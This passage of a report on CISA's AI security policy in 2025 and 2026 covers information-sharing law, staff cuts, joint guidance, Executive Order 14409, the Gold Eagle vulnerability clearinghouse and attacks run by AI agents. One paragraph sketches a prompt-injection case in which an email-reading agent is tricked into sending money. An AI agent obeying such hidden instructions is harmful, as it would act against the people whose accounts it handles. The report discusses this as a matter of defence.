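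| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force | Extension in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | No renewal |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Extension in a yearly spending law |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | Extension in a stopgap spending bill |

The February 2026 law renewed the act retroactively from its original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website. That may help companies that shared information during the first lapse, but it could not have reassured them at the time.

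As of early December 2026, the act was in force and due to expire on December 11. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years and the Senate version would not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, partly because of CISA's past work on disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency. The Trump administration's cyber officials have asked for a simple extension.

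Estimates of the damage differ widely. One congressional staff member predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent, a figure that CNAS repeats. In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share. Neither statement is a measurement, and Daniel mainly sees companies that had already joined a sharing group, but his observation is stronger evidence than a forecast. If the uncertainty did discourage newcomers, it matters more for AI than for older kinds of threat, because many AI companies are not yet in the habit of sharing.

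### Whether anyone used or updated the playbook

CISA said it would update the playbook regularly. An opinion article in CyberScoop predicted updates throughout 2025 and proposed additions. CISA does not appear to have published a revised version.

NIST's use of the playbook's definition is the clearest sign that the playbook had any influence. The NIST slides are undated, but they refer to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, so NIST was still using the definition after the change of government. Cisco wrote approvingly about the second exercise and its effect on the draft, but it had taken part in the exercise and did not discuss how anyone used the playbook.

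There seems to be no public account of a company submitting the checklist after a real attack. This is weak evidence that none did, because CISA removes victims' names and many reports would carry labels that forbid publication. CISA could have published the number of AI reports it received without identifying anyone, which would have shown whether the process was working. Companies share information partly to receive warnings in return, and Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to staff and budget cuts.

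### The planned AI information-sharing center

The AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, which would do much of what the playbook describes. Industries such as finance, water and health care already have such centers, through which their members exchange warnings about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the new center to DHS, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

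One weakness of the playbook is that it gives companies a procedure but no institution devoted to AI. A permanent center could fix this, but it would not by itself fix the legal gap. CNAS points out that the Action Plan relies on existing channels for sharing vulnerabilities, which depend on the 2015 act.

Progress was slow. On February 3, 2026, the day the act came back into force for the second time, CISA's head of cybersecurity, Nick Andersen, said the center was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials were considering several options, wanted to balance government and industry leadership, and hoped to avoid copying what companies already had. Those concerns are reasonable, but the administration had already been discussing them for about six months.

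Other groups have since taken on parts of this work. In July 2026 the White House announced that it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on vulnerabilities found by advanced AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). DHS also set up a new council for infrastructure operators that year, but its charter omits the liability protections that its predecessor's members had, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* noted.

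In November a White House task force on AI was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. CISA was not part of that task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

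## What became of the plan in 2025 and 2026

### The roadmap in the archive

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, six days after CISA released the playbook. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to change or drop anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. The revocation removed the mandate for part of the roadmap, but CISA had added other actions on its own and could continue those under its general powers.

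In April 2025 CISA posted the roadmap on its website again, with the word "ARCHIVE" on every page. The roadmap's title covered only 2023 and 2024, so it had already expired, and the label doesn't prove that the new leadership rejected the plan. CISA does not appear to have published another AI roadmap. It has since set out its AI work in directives, joint guides and a small part of a general strategy.

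### The loss of staff and leaders

Between the start of 2025 and May 2026, CISA lost about a third of its workforce through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had left, including many key experts in areas such as AI security. CISA had promised in the roadmap to recruit such experts. Lisa Einstein, the chief AI officer who had helped write the roadmap, left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026.

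The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had also gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office and that the administration had forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Sean Plankey withdrew from consideration for director in 2026.

The cuts seem to have had little to do with AI. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associated CISA with its former director Chris Krebs and his statements about the security of the 2020 election.

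Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and as many as 766 full-time jobs, about another quarter of the staff. Congress does not have to accept that request. The acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, though 300 hires would replace fewer than a third of the people who had left.

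The secure by design campaign, which CISA had meant to extend to AI, lost two of its leading officials, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, in April 2025. Some of its work continued, including on openness about software flaws, which had been one of its main demands. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and partners in the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published advice for software makers on setting up coordinated vulnerability disclosure programs, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

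### Joint guidance since 2025

CISA kept publishing AI guidance with other agencies and foreign governments, as it had planned in the roadmap. This work probably survived the cuts more easily than CISA's other AI work because a guide needs only a few experts to write it and the partners share the effort.

In May 2025 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It addresses the corruption of training data, a problem that signing finished models cannot solve. The agencies advise organizations to use reliable sources, record where data came from and how they changed, and use digital signatures to detect tampering. They also warn about data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stop resembling the data it was trained on. Drift can make a model less accurate even without an attack, so organizations need to keep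 checking the model's performance.

The December 2025 guide covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. CISA wrote it with Australia's cybersecurity agency and other partners. They ask operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether it suits the task, set rules for governing and testing it, and keep human oversight and failsafes. For example, staff at a water utility should be able to take over chemical dosing if the model fails. This advice is more demanding than advice for an office chatbot because a wrong output can hurt people before anyone has time to investigate.

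In 2026 CISA and its partners released a guide to the secure adoption of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reports that the guide's main recommendations are to start with low-risk tasks, include agents in existing security planning, and avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA also recommends strong identity management, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments.

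The advice on access is probably the most important. Suppose an agent reads a company's email and can also pay its invoices. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email, much as someone did in questions typed into MathGPT, and the agent might send money. If the agent can only draft payments for a person to approve, the same trick does less harm.

Andersen presented the guide as supporting Trump's cyber strategy, although its recommendations would have fit easily into the guidance from 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, CISA also issued guidance for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models.

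### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026, the government was also preparing for AI models that could find and exploit software flaws. In CISA's pilot, AI tools had sometimes offered only negligible gains, but newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos were capable enough to worry officials. Defenders wanted to use the same models to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Axios reported that other agencies got early access to Mythos but CISA did not. Officials were discussing access for CISA in June, but it is unclear whether the agency later received it. The initial exclusion was awkward because CISA is responsible for defending civilian federal networks and would have had to prepare other agencies for a tool it could not try itself.

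Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Its main element is a framework that lets the government request early access to frontier models and test them for security risks. CISA, the Treasury Department and the NSA are jointly responsible for setting up a classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center.

The order also requires CISA to work with the White House budget office, the national security adviser and the national cyber director on guidance for three purposes, which Cybersecurity Dive quoted:

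- faster cyber defense of civilian federal systems, with priority for the most vital;
- new or larger federal programs that provide defensive tools using AI;
- easier access to security tools for agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools include frontier models.

The third purpose could matter most to small operators. A rural hospital is unlikely to have a team that can run an advanced model and judge its findings, so access alone may not help much. The hospital also needs someone to tell it which flaws to fix and how. CISA has advisers who do this, but it had far fewer employees in 2026 than at the start of 2025.

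Within days of the order, Andersen promised federal agencies access to "specific" AI platforms, as well as new binding operational directives on fixing vulnerabilities, according to AFCEA's *CISA To Roll Out Several Initiatives in the Coming Days*.

### Directive 26-04: which flaws to fix first

CISA followed the order with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the directive directs civilian agencies to prioritize security updates based on demonstrable risk and whether attackers can exploit the flaw.

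Under this approach, an agency might first fix a moderate flaw that attackers are already exploiting on a public web server, then a more severe flaw on a machine with no internet connection. The order of repairs matters more as AI finds flaws faster than staff can install updates. Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

The directive also partly addresses the weakness GAO found in the 2024 risk assessments, which listed risks without ranking them. But it covers flaws in federal software, not the wider risks of using AI in infrastructure.

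### How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse works

The order also directed the treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, six weeks after Trump signed the order. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to participate. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse is managed jointly by the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War).

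It is meant to solve a problem of volume. If five companies scan the same popular program with similar models, they may all find the same flaw and send its maker five reports. Some reports may also be wrong, and the maker's staff have to check them. From the published descriptions, Gold Eagle is supposed to work roughly as follows:

1. AI developers, or other organizations using their models, scan software for flaws. Gold Eagle coordinates the scans to reduce duplication.
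2. Gold Eagle receives the reports, merges duplicates and checks that the flaws are real.
3. It decides which flaws need attention first.
4. It discloses them through VINCE, a platform from Carnegie Mellon University that is CISA's main tool for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.
5. The makers of the software write patches.
6. Gold Eagle helps distribute the patches and advice on their priority, and agencies and infrastructure operators install them.

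The order gives the Treasury the leading role, while CISA contributes an existing disclosure system and its experience with vendors. Before the signing, Axios described a draft with this arrangement as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning people about them. That seems right about who is in charge, though much of the practical work still goes through CISA's program.

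Gold Eagle does not replace that program. CISA tells people reporting flaws in the traditional way to keep using VINCE, and companies under attack to use the existing incident channels. The bank with the tampered fraud-detection model would still report through the channel described in the playbook.

Gold Eagle also differs from the trial CISA planned in 2023, which was to take a flaw in an AI system through coordinated disclosure. The clearinghouse handles flaws that AI has found in any software, including programs that contain no AI. Its process ends with a patch, which may not fix a fault in what a model has learned.

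The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but did not explain most of the rules. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) asks which companies will take part, how officials will choose the software to test, and how long participants will keep findings to themselves. The timing is difficult because publishing a flaw before a patch exists helps attackers, while keeping it secret for long leaves organizations outside the program unaware that they need to protect the vulnerable software they use.

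It is also unclear whether software makers will promise to write patches, or whether operators will promise to install them. A utility may have to interrupt service to update a control system, and the flaw may be in a component that its supplier bought from another company. Gold Eagle can speed up the discovery of flaws much more easily than it can remove these obstacles. Companies also need to know whether the 2015 information-sharing act covers what they contribute, and Wiley suggests they look for additional protection in the terms of participation.

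### Attacks run by AI agents

On November 30, 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate parts of their intrusions. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) lists five toolkits for doing this, including ARTEX, Cairn and HexStrike. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

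CISA does not think these toolkits have changed the methods attackers use or the vulnerabilities they look for. Agents let attackers work faster, target more organizations and try more ways into each one. The agency's advice is therefore mostly familiar:

- take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and protect the rest;
- install updates promptly, starting with the flaws that pose the highest risk, for which CISA recommends the framework in Directive 26-04;
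- use login methods that a fake website or email can't defeat;
- give each account only the permissions it needs.

This view applies the roadmap's premise to attackers' tools. It is plausible because an agent that makes many attempts still needs a weakness to exploit. But faster attacks can make an old defense inadequate even when its principle is sound. An organization that takes two weeks to install an urgent update may have been safe enough when attackers needed a month to exploit the flaw, but it would not be if agents needed a day. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) describes the protections companies need as the same but more urgent.

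Without a count of the incidents, or of how many succeeded, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in attacks comes from AI. GAO noted in its November 2026 assessment that defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in source code.

### The argument over CISA's capacity

Former officials and industry sources told Axios in May that CISA was too weak for its new tasks. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said it lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it normally would. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, wanted the agency to help develop the government's plan rather than wait for "marching orders". One industry source complained that companies no longer knew whom to contact with threat intelligence, which would undermine the playbook even if its checklist was good.

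Andersen answered such doubts at a conference in June by pointing to the new order. "You'll see us all over that executive order," he said, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He said CISA would work with AI developers to secure their models, use AI to defend networks, and help businesses and states govern their use of AI.

His reply shows that the White House gave CISA work to do, but it doesn't rebut the critics' main point, that CISA lacked the staff to do it. The agency did issue a directive and help start Gold Eagle that summer, so the most pessimistic accounts look exaggerated. But these are headquarters tasks, so it is harder to judge from them whether CISA could help hundreds of utilities at once during a wave of attacks.

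Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Andersen was defending his agency, some of the critics had led it or its predecessor, and several others spoke anonymously. Axios noted that some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts. The 2024 assessments partly support that doubt, because CISA left likelihood out of its template while it still had its full staff. More staff would help the agency reach more operators, but would not by itself have fixed that mistake.

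### The White House task force and CISA 2030

In October 2026 Trump announced another body to deal with AI's security risks, the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. It was meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Public discussions of the group did not include CISA.

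CISA's absence was odd because coordinating with infrastructure operators is one of its basic duties. Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble with that work without the agency. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the group's November talks on reporting AI-powered attacks dealt partly with operators' fear of legal consequences. CISA had already faced that problem with the playbook.

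Others wanted to give CISA a larger role. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) described a report that called for making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools.

CISA set out its own goals on October 26 in a 10-page strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. The strategy largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). CISA says it will lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, "including superintelligence and quantum computing," as Pogorelec (2026) summarizes it in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*. Given the administration's vocabulary, "superintelligence" almost certainly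 means AI in general, not a hypothetical system that outperforms people at everything. The strategy therefore doesn't extend CISA's work from cybersecurity to AI alignment.

*CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reports that CISA also wants to lead the assessment and "rapid deployment" of emerging technology for cybersecurity. So the strategy covers defending with AI and securing AI, but in much less detail than the roadmap, which had 24 objectives on AI alone. Unlike the roadmap, the strategy has deadlines. CISA is to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, and it promised that within 180 days, or by late April 2027, it would have an approach to implementing the strategy and measuring the outcomes.
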